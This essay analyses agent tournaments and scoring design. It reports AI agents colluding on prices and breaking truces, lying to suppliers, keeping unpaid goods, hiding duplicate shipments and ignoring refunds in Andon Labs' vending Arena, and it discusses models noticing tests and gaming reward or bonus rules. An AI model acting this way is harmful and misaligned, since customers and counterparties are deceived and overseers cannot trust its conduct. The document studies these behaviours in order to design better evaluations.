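Breaking the truce earns Sol an extra $12.70 on the first day. If its rivals only match the new price, Sol then earns 10 cents a day less than it would under the truce, and the gain takes 127 days to disappear. If they respond with a price war at $1.60, Sol earns $5.50 a day less, and the gain is gone by the third day of the war. So a truce holds only if the agents expect a harsh response to cheating, and Opus 5's first response was mild. Near the end of the year, even a harsh response has little time to reduce Sol's profit, so an agent that is trying only to maximize its final balance has almost no reason to keep the truce.

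Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts don't show how reliably each model kept its agreements, because an agent that makes more truces has more to break. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. It offered rivals wholesale discounts for keeping their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused.

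TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements, such as dividing up the products or setting price floors. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across the six games. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 never lied to customers directly but ignored requests from people who were owed money.

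Shortly before these reports, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because a model may rarely deceive people across a broad set of tests and still do so often in a long game where its only stated goal is money.

### The models of September 2026

Andon Labs next tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol won three of their four Arena games and averaged $10,530, ahead of Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. With only four games, one of three equally good agents would win at least three about a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's lead is more convincing because it also earned far more than the other two in solo play, where each model had six runs.

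None of the three took part in a cartel. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, which was a sharp change from Opus 5 two months earlier.

But all three lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This standard is sensible because models often misremember prices. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested from its current supplier but not received. The new supplier matched the invented price.

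The lie saved 35 cents a can, or $350 per thousand cans, in a test where Opus 5.5 finished with an average of $9,235. It worked because the simulated supplier accepted the claim without checking it. The lie would have failed if the supplier had asked to see an invoice, so some of the incentive to deceive comes from how Andon Labs built the suppliers.

GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 lied to both rivals and suppliers, refused most refunds, and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

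### Whether the misconduct paid

For five of the models, Andon Labs' solo results and the reported Arena balances allow a rough comparison.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

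Every model earned less with rivals nearby. Opus 5 joined cartels in every game and lost the largest share of its income, while Opus 5.5 joined none and lost the smallest. This is the opposite of what one would expect if cartels kept profits up, but the two models faced different opponents, and Opus 5 might have lost even more without its cartels. The comparison mostly shows that the cartels did not protect Opus 5 from competition.

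Other results also weigh against the idea that deception wins. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without deceiving anyone. Fable 5 started all the cartels in its games and came last. GPT-6 Astra leads the solo table with $15,515, and Andon Labs says the model never lied. But GPT-6 Sol lied and came second in that table, at about an eighth of Astra's running cost.

A single lie can raise an agent's profit, as the one about the soda price did. Over a whole year, though, finding good suppliers, keeping the machine stocked and pricing sensibly seem to matter more. An organiser who sees only the final balances cannot tell which agents earned them honestly.

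It is also hard to tell how much of the misconduct the score caused. The agents in each round had the same goal, but only some colluded or lied, so a profit score is not enough to produce this behaviour in every model. The differences must come largely from how the companies trained the models. The score may still have contributed, but every agent in every game was working for its bank balance, so there is no game without a profit goal for comparison. Separating the effects of the score and the training would take two experiments, one that varies the instruction given to the same model and one that varies the training under the same instruction.

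### The same model with different instructions

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. In each round, each copy received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself earlier. The copies could not send each other messages, and the prompts did not mention collusion.

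The three economists compared the outcome with the equilibrium price for two competing sellers and with the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. In a common version of the demand model they used, with a cost of 1 per unit, the equilibrium price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each seller earns roughly 50% more at the monopoly price, at customers' expense.

The economists tried two wordings of the prompt, both of which told the agent to put long-run profit first. The first added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, while the second reminded it that pricing below its competitor usually increases the quantity sold. Prices were above the equilibrium level with both wordings, but they were higher with the first, which brought profits close to the monopoly level. Agents given the first wording also wrote more in their notes about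 avoiding price wars, which may explain the difference.

Neither sentence looks like an invitation to collude, and a lawyer would probably approve both. In a tournament where entrants write their own prompts, an entrant could therefore get collusive prices without asking for or even wanting them. A judge would also find it difficult to prove anything from the text.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the Arena differs from this market in many ways, most obviously because its agents can write to each other. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much "do whatever it takes" contributed to Opus 5's cartels. But the phrase probably had some effect, since much milder wording changed prices in a simpler game. Andon Labs could test this by running the same models with an added line telling them to obey the law and honour their agreements.

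### Training on what sells

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the second kind of experiment. ("Moloch" is a popular name for a situation in which competition pushes everyone towards something nobody wants.) El and Zou had small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A larger model played the audience and chose between competing versions. They then trained the small models further on the winning versions and compared the new output with the old.

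| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales pitches | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election messages | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. Each percentage is relative to the model's starting rate, which matters most for the largest increase. A rise of 188.6% could mean that false posts went from 2 in 100 to about 6 in 100, or from 20 to about 58.

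Training on winning pitches can make lying more common, even though nobody in this experiment rewarded lying itself. Suppose 10 of every 100 pitches contain a false claim, and that these win 60% of their contests while honest ones win 50%. The winners are then 6 false pitches and 45 honest ones, so the false share of the training texts is 11.8%. If the model reproduces that mix and the process repeats, the share rises to 13.8% and then 16.1%, while the organiser sees only that sales are going up.

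This is the same kind of selection that operates between entrants in a tournament, but it happens during a model's training. It would not happen if false pitches won less often than honest ones. They could well win less often with real customers, who can return a product and warn their friends, whereas El and Zou's simulated buyers never received anything. The direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than its size.

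Andon Labs argues that its results have a similar origin, and that models misbehave if their training environments have rewarded it. The Arena games cannot confirm this, because the companies do not publish enough about their training for outsiders to trace a broken truce to it. The experiment by El and Zou makes the explanation plausible. It also means that a profit-scored tournament could have a lasting effect if developers trained models on the winning games, even if no single game did any harm.

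### How much a simulated year can show

The agents often know they are in a simulation. In one game, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A person who lies in a board game isn't necessarily dishonest, so perhaps Opus 5 was only playing the game it had been given.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has replied that people usually understand the difference between a game and real life, and that nobody has yet shown that current models do. The reply is fair, but it shifts the burden of proof without showing that a model that breaks truces over simulated water would behave the same way with real customers. Andon Labs acknowledges that its results are closer to individual observations than to a firm basis for ranking models by reliability.

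Recognising the test can also make an agent more cautious rather than more ruthless. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a November post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2. The model recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions, and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It then placed only small orders, so it missed out on bulk prices, and came twelfth. A model that recognises the test may therefore behave worse, or more cautiously, than it would in a real shop, and its profit score does not show which.

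Agents that sell to real customers face different pressures. In December 2025 Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* put one Claude agent in charge of a vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices, with a second agent as its chief executive and a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism reports that the kiosk agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Its main problem appears to have been that it was too generous, not too greedy. The case is weak evidence about cartels, because the kiosk ran on an older model and had no competitor.

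An agent told that only the balance counts, and to do whatever it takes, could also reasonably read this as permission to fix prices. Two facts partly answer this objection. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 had a profit goal too and did not fix prices, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 described price-fixing as illegal before they pursued it, so they were not simply ignorant of the law. Neither fact settles whether the models took the instruction to override the law within the game. Either way, an organiser cannot assume that agents will fill the gaps in such an instruction with common sense, as a human employee might, because some of these agents formed cartels.

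The Arena also had no working penalties. Agents could report one another to the management, but it never acted on complaints. GPT-5.6 Sol's request for a fine against Opus 5 therefore led to no fine, and nobody penalised Sol for breaking the agreement first. Real shops face courts, regulators and customers who stop coming back, and some of the agents that colluded might not have if they had expected a fine. The Arena is better evidence of what models do when only profit counts than of how they would behave in a market with enforced rules.

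## From score to prize: risk-taking, effort and sabotage

Andon Labs ranked its vending agents by bank balance but paid nobody. An organiser who does pay must also choose a prize schedule. Under a piece rate, a fixed payment for each unit of score, an entrant cares only about its own agent's profit. When prizes depend on rank, the entrant cares how that profit compares with everyone else's. The schedule therefore affects how much effort and risk are worthwhile, and whether an entrant gains by hurting a rival.

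### How a gap between prizes produces effort

The standard model of prizes for rank comes from labour economics. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) compares paying workers for output with paying them by rank, as a company does when several vice-presidents compete to become president.

In the simplest version there are two contestants. Each chooses an amount of effort, μ, and luck, ε, raises or lowers the result:

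output = μ + ε.

The contestant with the higher output receives the prize W₁ and the other receives W₂, however small the margin. Effort μ costs C(μ), and each extra unit costs more than the one before.

An extra unit of effort pays off only by raising the chance of winning. In an even contest, it raises that chance by g(0), which is large when luck plays a small part and small when luck plays a large one. (Technically, g(0) is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two contestants' luck.) The extra unit is therefore worth (W₁ − W₂) × g(0) on average, and a contestant does best to keep adding effort until the next unit costs exactly that much:

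C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0),

where C′(μ) is the cost of the next unit.

For example, suppose μ units of effort cost £μ²/10, so the next unit costs about £μ/5. The organiser has £1,000 to spend in every row below.

| Prizes for winner and loser | Chance gained per unit of effort | Value of an extra unit | Effort by each contestant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £1,000 and £0 | 1 point | £10 | 50 |
| £800 and £200 | 1 point | £6 | 30 |
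| £1,000 and £0 | 0.5 points | £5 | 25 |

Giving the loser £200 cuts effort from 50 to 30, because winning is then worth £600 more than losing. Doubling the influence of luck instead cuts effort from 50 to 25. Reducing luck, as dev.fun does by dealing each poker deck twice, therefore also gives entrants more reason to improve their agents.

The total prize money, by contrast, determines whether people enter at all. In the first row, each contestant spends £250 on effort for an average prize of £500. If the effort cost more than £500, neither would enter.

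Since the two contestants are identical and work equally hard, luck decides the winner. The prize has motivated them to work, but the organiser has learned nothing about who is better. Removing all the luck would not help. If the higher effort always won, each contestant would want to work slightly harder than the other, until one of them did better by giving up, and no level of effort would be stable. Lazear and Rosen conclude that contests of this kind work only when chance is a significant factor.

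A piece rate of £10 per unit would also lead each contestant to choose an effort of 50, at the same average cost of £1,000. Lazear and Rosen show that this equivalence holds generally if contestants do not mind risk, so the choice between the schedules depends on practical matters. Ranking can be easier, because a judge only has to decide which agent did better, not by how much. It also cancels out anything that raises or lowers every score together, such as a market slump. Paying everyone who passes a fixed standard can also produce the same effort, and nobody gains by harming a rival because rivals' scores do not affect the payment.

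The contestants in this model do not communicate or collude, and they cannot choose how variable their output is. Trading agents in a tournament may do all three.

### One prize or several

With only two contestants, money for the loser weakens effort. In a larger field, a second prize could also encourage entrants who have little hope of coming first. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, worked out when a second prize increases total effort, which the organiser in their model wants to maximise. The model leaves out luck. Contestants differ in ability, and each knows only its own.

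The organiser should put all the money into a single first prize if each extra unit of effort costs a contestant no more than the last. If each extra unit costs more, several prizes may be better.

A small version with three entrants shows the trade-off. Each entrant's ability, a, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and effort costs its amount divided by a, so able entrants work more cheaply. An entrant comes first with probability a² and second with probability 2a(1 − a). With a first prize V₁ and a second prize V₂, equilibrium effort is

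effort = V₁ × (2/3)a³ + V₂ × (a² − (4/3)a³).

| Prizes | Effort at ability 0.3 | Effort at ability 0.9 | Average total for three entrants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £1,000 | 18 | 486 | 500 |
| £700 and £300 | 29 | 292 | 350 |

The second prize gives the weaker entrant something to aim for, but it also makes second place more comfortable for the stronger entrant, who cuts back by much more than the weaker one adds. In this example, a second prize raises total effort only if costs rise faster than the cube of effort, so that doubling effort multiplies its cost by more than eight. When costs rise that steeply, a strong entrant's last units of effort cost so much that prize money has little influence on them, while a weak entrant's first units cost little. *Effort-Maximizing Contests* takes this reasoning to its limit in a contest with many entrants. If costs rise ever more steeply and the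 first unit of effort costs almost nothing, it is best to give nearly everyone a prize.

Entrants in agent tournaments face both kinds of cost. Playing another thousand poker hands with a language model costs about as much as the previous thousand. When improving the agent, however, the first few mistakes are usually easy to fix, while the last few rating points can take weeks. The choice of prizes also depends on the organiser's aim. An organiser who wants one excellent agent cares mainly about the strongest entrants, and the second prize in the example reduces their effort. An organiser who wants many people to learn to build agents may accept that loss.

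Fixed prizes can also make a lenient judge stricter, because a judge who must rank the entries cannot give them all full marks. *Optimal contests* (2024) cites Letina, Liu and Netzer (2020), who found that a contest can give a lenient judge a reason to punish contestants who shirk.

### What it is worth to harm a rival

The three trading agents from the first section, A, B and C, had profits of 120, 100 and 80, and their organiser had £1,000 to pay. B's entrant can now either improve B so that it earns another 20 or find a way to make A lose 20. The piece rate below is £3.33 per unit of profit, which pays out the same £1,000 on the original profits. Tied winners split the prize.

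| Schedule | Gain if B earns 20 more | Gain if A loses 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Piece rate | £67 | £0 |
| Proportional shares | £42 | £24 |
| Winner-takes-all | £500 | £500 |

A piece rate gives B's entrant no reason to attack A. Under winner-takes-all, improving B and attacking A would each turn a 20-point gap into a tie, so the entrant will choose whichever takes less effort. If breaking A's supply line takes an afternoon and developing a better forecasting method takes a month, the entrant will choose the attack.

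Proportional shares lie in between. B's original share is 100 ÷ 300, or £333. Earning 20 more raises it to 120 ÷ 320, or £375, while costing A 20 raises it to 100 ÷ 280, or £357. The attack also gives C's entrant an extra £19 for doing nothing. Sabotage under this schedule partly benefits bystanders, which makes it less attractive in a large field. For small changes, the value of taking one unit from rivals, relative to earning one more, is

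p ÷ (1 − p),

where p is the agent's share of total profit. In a field of 20 equal agents, p is 5% and harm is worth about a nineteenth as much as honest profit. An agent with more than half the total profit is in the opposite position and gains more from a unit of damage than from a unit of its own earnings.

Edward Lazear later added sabotage to the theory of tournaments in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989). In the two-contestant model, taking one unit from a rival's output raises a contestant's chance of winning as much as adding one unit to their own. Each is worth (W₁ − W₂) × g(0), or £10 with the earlier numbers. Narrowing the prizes to £800 and £200 lowers this to £6. Lazear concluded that firms whose workers can harm one another have good reason to make pay more equal, even though this also weakens the incentive to work.

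Tournament organisers can also remove the means of doing harm. Agents in ARC Prize's contest tackle their environments separately, so they cannot damage a rival's play, however steep the prize schedule. The vending agents shared customers and could write to one another, so Opus 4.6 could send its competitors to expensive suppliers. Much of what happens in a shared market is harder to classify as either sabotage or ordinary competition. Breaking a truce, for instance, raises one agent's sales and lowers its rivals', and a ban on everything that hurts a competitor would rule out ordinary competition too.

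### A bad bet with a good chance of winning

Prizes for rank can also make a gamble with a lower expected profit attractive. Suppose 19 of 20 trading agents each earn a guaranteed profit of 100. The last agent can choose the same safe strategy or a gamble that pays 200 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, for an expected profit of only 50.

Under winner-takes-all, the safe strategy leads to a 20-way tie and a 1 in 20 chance of the prize. The gamble wins outright one time in four. With a prize of £1,000, gambling raises the entrant's expected winnings from £50 to £250 but halves the agent's expected profit.

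The other entrants can make the same calculation. Gambling gives each entrant a better chance of winning than playing safe, whatever the others do, so all 20 gamble. Each is then back to a 1 in 20 chance, but average profit has fallen from 100 to 50. An organiser who judges the contest only by the winning score may not notice the fall, because in 99.7% of such contests at least one gamble succeeds and the winner earns 200.

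If the top ten of the 20 agents receive equal prizes and all of an agent's rivals play safe, the agent wins a prize half the time by playing safe and still only a quarter of the time by gambling. Gambling is the better choice only when the organiser pays fewer than five places, because the chance of winning a prize by playing safe is then below 1 in 4. This is a reason to spread the prize money even where Moldovanu and Sela's model, which leaves out gambling, would favour a single prize.

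The temptation to gamble is strongest for an agent that is behind. Near the end of a trading contest, a safe profit of 10 doesn't help an agent that trails the leader by 50, whereas a leader usually prefers to protect its position. An entrant that can win by gambling may also have less reason to work hard. *Choosing your own luck* studies this connection between risk and effort in a model where contestants choose both.

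### Exaggerated forecasts

Forecasting contests have the same problem in a purer form, because a forecaster can take more risk simply by reporting a different number. The usual score for a forecast y, a probability between 0 and 1, is

R = 1 − (y − x)²,

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the organiser pays in proportion to R, honesty is the best policy. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 and reports 0.8 expects a score of 0.84, while reporting 0.95 would lower the expected score to about 0.82.

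When only the best score wins, a forecaster can gain by misreporting her beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event is 80% likely and one who believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

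Real entrants reason this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, told the contest platform Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. This was a sensible response to the rules, but the organiser received forecasts tuned to beat other entrants' forecasts as well as to be accurate.

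Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest which picks its winner by a fixed rule, without any randomness, can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Their remedy is a lottery called ELF. For a single event with n forecasters, forecaster i wins the prize with probability

fᵢ = 1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the other forecasters).

Everyone starts with an equal chance, and a forecaster's chance goes up or down according to how the score compares with the others' average. The probabilities always add up to 1. The forecaster who believes 0.8, facing a rival who reports 0.9, would assess her chances as follows:

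| Her report | Chance if the best score wins | Chance under ELF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 20% | 50.5% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 49.4% |

Honesty is now the better choice, though only by about one percentage point. The method's drawback is that much of the result is random. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that for one event and two forecasters, under mild technical conditions, no other mechanism that makes honesty the best choice is better at picking the more accurate forecaster.

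Their second method, I-ELF, holds one lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but this can take a great many events. If two forecasters' average scores differ by 0.02, the better one has a 51% chance of winning each lottery and needs roughly 6,800 events to have a 95% chance of the prize. The events must also be independent, which might be true of unrelated questions about politics and the weather, but not of technology shares that tend to rise and fall together.

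The single-lottery method does not need independence, and an organiser could adapt it to trading profits by capping them and converting them to a scale from 0 to 1. In the example with 20 agents, let a profit of 200 count as 1. The safe strategy then has a 5% chance of the prize and the gamble only 3.75%, so no agent gains by gambling. The lottery works much like a piece rate with tickets in place of money, and the organiser can still advertise one large prize. However, the best trader would usually lose, which might be hard to explain if the contest were advertised as a search for the best trader.

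### Adding up matches

An organiser can count matches won or add up points, as in the 2007 poker events. The choice also matters in games where both sides can gain, unlike in poker.

Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments are the best-known illustration. If both programs cooperated in a round, each received 3 points, and if both defected, each received 1. If only one defected, it received 5 and the other received nothing. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points. Tit for Tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second, larger tournament, which Tit for Tat also won.

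Tit for Tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It always finishes level or exactly five points behind. Over 200 rounds against a program that always defects, it loses the first round 0 to 5, then both programs score 1 point in each of the other 199, and it loses the match 199 to 204.

A tournament of three programs is enough to show how it can still come first. The Grudger below cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match.

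| Program | Against Tit for Tat | Against the Grudger | Against Always Defect | Total points | Matches won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit for Tat | n/a | 600 | 199 | 799 | 0 |
| Grudger | 600 | n/a | 199 | 799 | 0 |
| Always Defect | 204 | 204 | n/a | 408 | 2 |

Always Defect wins both its matches but comes last on total points. Ranking programs by matches won makes taking a point from the opponent as valuable as earning one, which creates the same incentive for sabotage as a winner-takes-all prize. Ranking them by total points rewards programs that find ways for both sides to do well.

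But a program's total points depend on who else enters, as profit did in the trading tournaments. If a second Always Defect replaces the Grudger, Tit for Tat scores 398 and the two defectors score 404 each, so Tit for Tat comes last. Ranking by total points also lets one program help another by deliberately losing to it, as teams of entries did in a later repeat of the tournament.

### Alpha Arena

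We can compare these calculations with how agents behave in Alpha Arena, a series of contests in which language models trade with real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, which the start-up ran in October and November 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade contracts on six cryptocurrencies. The models could bet on prices rising or falling and use leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money behind it. All six received the same market data and instructions and made a decision every two or three minutes. Their only goal was to maximise profit, although Nof1 also showed them their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk.

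Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the results after 17 days:

| Model | Return |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | +22.32% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.81% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.71% |
| GPT-5 | −62.66% |

The models lost 28% on average. Qwen, the winner, consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of those taken by GPT-5 and Gemini, and reported the highest confidence in its trades whether or not they did well. This fits the idea that ranking by return tends to put a big risk-taker first, but it is very weak evidence, since the biggest risk-taker of six models would win one time in six by chance.

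It also doesn't show that competing for rank made the models take more risks. Nof1 chose the models and wrote the prompt, so no outside entrants were setting the level of risk to win a prize. In early trials the models had traded so often that fees wiped out their gains, so Nof1 introduced leverage and encouraged fewer, larger positions, sized partly by the model's stated confidence. Those instructions are a simpler explanation for large bets than tournament theory.

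One of Claude's trades shows how much leverage magnified luck. On 19 October, with about $10,300 in its account, it bought roughly $67,000 worth of bitcoin, so every 1% change in the price would add or remove 6.5% of the account. The price rose, and by the next morning Claude was up 23% since the start, slightly more than Qwen's winning return at the end of the season. If the season had lasted only two days, Claude would have looked like a skilled trader, but two weeks later it had lost almost a third of its money.

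### Four contests at once

Nof1's next season, Season 1.5, comes closer to a test of the theory because it varied the conditions. Eight models traded contracts based on American technology shares for about two weeks, starting on 20 November 2025. Each model had $10,000 in each of four parallel contests, for a total of $320,000 across all the models. According to Sina, one contest was a baseline, one enforced strict limits on losses, one showed the models their rivals' account values and rankings, and one loosened the limits on leverage.

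ThinkAdvisor (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg story, reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of the money. The best result came from Grok 4.20 in the contest that showed the rankings, where it made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. Sina puts Grok's return at 34.59% in that contest and 12.11% across all four contests.

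The best of the 32 results came from the contest in which agents could see the rankings, but this is weak evidence that seeing them helps an agent trade. Each contest produced a quarter of the results, so the best would come from that contest one time in four even if the rankings had no effect. Sina notes that the experiment cannot show whether Grok traded so little because it could see its rivals or because of market conditions. Tournament theory predicts, more specifically, that trailing agents will take more risk and leading agents less. Testing this would require comparing each model's leverage at different ranks, with and without the rankings visible.

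The returns look much like what chance could produce. If all 32 came from a single bell curve with an average of −33% and a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, about five would be profitable and the best would be around +35%. The season produced six profitable results and a top return of 34.59%. The standard deviation was chosen to fit these results, and real differences between the models could produce similar figures. Still, the headline results give no reason to think that Grok was a better trader than the rest.

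Separating skill from luck would take far more runs. The six returns in the first season had a standard deviation of about 35 points. If one model's returns varied that much from run to run, detecting a true difference of 10 points between two models with reasonable confidence would take around 100 runs of each. At 17 days per run, running them one after another would take more than four and a half years. Running many copies at the same time would be quicker and would average out the randomness in the models' decisions, but every copy would face the same market, so a model that mostly bets on rising prices would look good in all of them if prices happened to rise.

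Even so, the winner of a contest will nearly always have made money. ThinkAdvisor reports that Flat Circle, a blog that tracked 11 contests of this kind, found at least one profitable model in every one, but the median model was profitable in only two. Jim Moran, who writes the blog, considers most of these experiments too short and too noisy for firm conclusions. An organiser who announces only the winner's return therefore misleads people about how well such agents trade.

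Trading habits are easier to measure than skill, because a model makes many decisions in a single run. Nof1 found that Claude rarely bet on falling prices in the first season or in the trials before it, whereas Gemini often did. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, described the same contrast in the later season, and said that Qwen still readily used high leverage. Other habits changed, such as how often Qwen traded. It completed 43 trades in the whole first season and 1,418 in a single contest of the next. An organiser could probably learn from a few runs which models tend to make large bets, but not which of them will make money.

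Nof1 plans longer contests with more comparison groups, including a simple buy-and-hold strategy, though Sina reports that the second full season has not yet begun. Those changes would help measure trading skill. To learn how prizes for rank affect an agent's risk-taking, Nof1 would also need to run the same models in the same market under two instructions, one to maximise profit and the other to maximise the chance of finishing first.

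## Adding rewards and penalties for specified behaviours

Agents in Andon Labs' Arena could leave refunds unpaid without penalty. An organiser who cares about such behaviour can add it to the score. This means defining the behaviour in advance, finding a person or program that can recognise it, and deciding how much profit each good or bad act is worth.

### The price of a violation

Suppose a trading agent can earn 100 by breaking the rules twice, or 70 by keeping to them. If only profit counts, breaking the rules is the better choice. The two violations bring in an extra 30, or 15 each, so a penalty changes the choice only if it exceeds 15 per violation. If the judge catches only half of all violations, the agent can expect to pay for one of the two, and the penalty has to exceed 30. In general,

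penalty > extra profit per violation ÷ share of violations caught.

The table applies this rule and several alternatives to the same choice. The organiser sets the values of f, b and k.

| Rule | Score | Honesty pays if the judge catches all | Honesty pays if the judge catches half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | profit − f × violations caught | f > 15 | f > 30 |
| Bonus | profit + b × temptations resisted | b > 15 | b > 30 |
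| Multiplier | profit × (1 − k × violations caught) | k > 0.15 | k > 0.30 |
| Gate | profit if the judge finds no violation, otherwise 0 | always | yes, 70 against 25 |
| Separate reporting | profit and violations, side by side | depends on the reader | depends on the reader |

A bonus for each temptation the agent resists has the same effect on this choice as a penalty of the same size. (An agent also collects the bonus for a violation that the judge misses, which is why the bonus has to double as well.)

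With a multiplier, the penalty for a violation grows with profit. If k is 0.2, an agent that has earned 100 points loses 20 for a violation, and one that has earned 1,000 loses 200. This suits an organiser who expects the gains from cheating to grow in the same way. But if an agent has lost money, the multiplier improves its score when it breaks a rule, because multiplying a loss of 100 by 0.8 reduces it to 80.

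A gate, such as ANAC's power to disqualify entrants, can't take away more than the agent's profit. If the judge catches only one violation in ten, both of the agent's violations go undetected 81% of the time. Its expected score is then 81, which is higher than the 70 it would get without violations. A penalty would still deter the agent if it exceeded 150 per violation. A gate also gives an agent no reason to stop committing violations once it knows that the judge has caught it.

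Violations rarely all add the same amount to an agent's profit. If an agent earns 70 by behaving honestly, 90 with one violation and 100 with two, a penalty of 16 per violation changes these profits to 70, 74 and 68, so the agent commits one violation. To prevent both, the organiser has to set the penalty above 20, the amount the first violation adds.

An organiser can publish profit and violations side by side instead of setting a penalty for each violation. Readers who think a violation does less than 15 points of harm will prefer the agent that earned 100, and others will prefer the one that earned 70. The Scaling Trust Arena, described in a later section, scores utility and security separately. But a cash prize usually needs a single ranking, and if the organiser ranks agents by profit alone, the only penalty for violations is damage to the entrant's reputation.

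All these thresholds assume that the entrant wants the highest expected score, so they can fail under winner-takes-all. Suppose the agent faces nine honest rivals that each earn 70, and the judge catches half of all violations. If the agent is honest too, it has a 1 in 10 chance of the prize. If it cheats, it wins whenever the judge misses both violations, which is a 1 in 4 chance. Raising the penalty from 31 to 1,000 doesn't help, because a cheat that escapes loses no points and a cheat that is caught has lost the prize anyway. To deter cheating, the organiser would have to catch more than about 68% of violations, or award at least three equal prizes so that an honest agent has at least a 30% chance of winning one.

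### Bonuses that agents can manufacture

Suppose the organiser of a vending tournament awards 5 points for every agreement an agent keeps. Two agents that would have traded 100 cans under one agreement can instead make 100 agreements for one can each. If the messages needed for each agreement reduce an agent's score by 0.1 points, each agent loses 10 points and collects 500. A competitor that earns 100 points by serving customers well would finish far behind them.

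Each extra instance earns the agent the bonus minus whatever it gives up to produce that instance, so the agent benefits from producing more until the loss equals the bonus or the organiser stops awarding it. Capping the bonus at ten agreements would limit it to 50 points. Basing the bonus on the share of agreements kept, rather than the number, removes the gain from splitting one agreement into several. But an agent could then keep 99 trivial agreements, break the only one that matters, and still score 99%. Weighting each agreement by its value prevents this, provided the agents cannot inflate the values.

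Penalties are harder to farm than rewards because no agent wants to be penalised, but an agent may try to get its rivals penalised. GPT-5.6 Sol asked the Arena's management to fine Opus 5 for breaking a truce that Sol had broken first. If management had acted on every complaint, the other agents would have had a reason to complain too.

### Rewards that cancel out

Designers of reinforcement-learning systems add rewards for progress towards a goal, a practice called reward shaping, because a learner may otherwise reach the goal too rarely to learn from it. Researchers know that these rewards can teach unintended behaviour. In a famous case, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

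Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s of the environment. Whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

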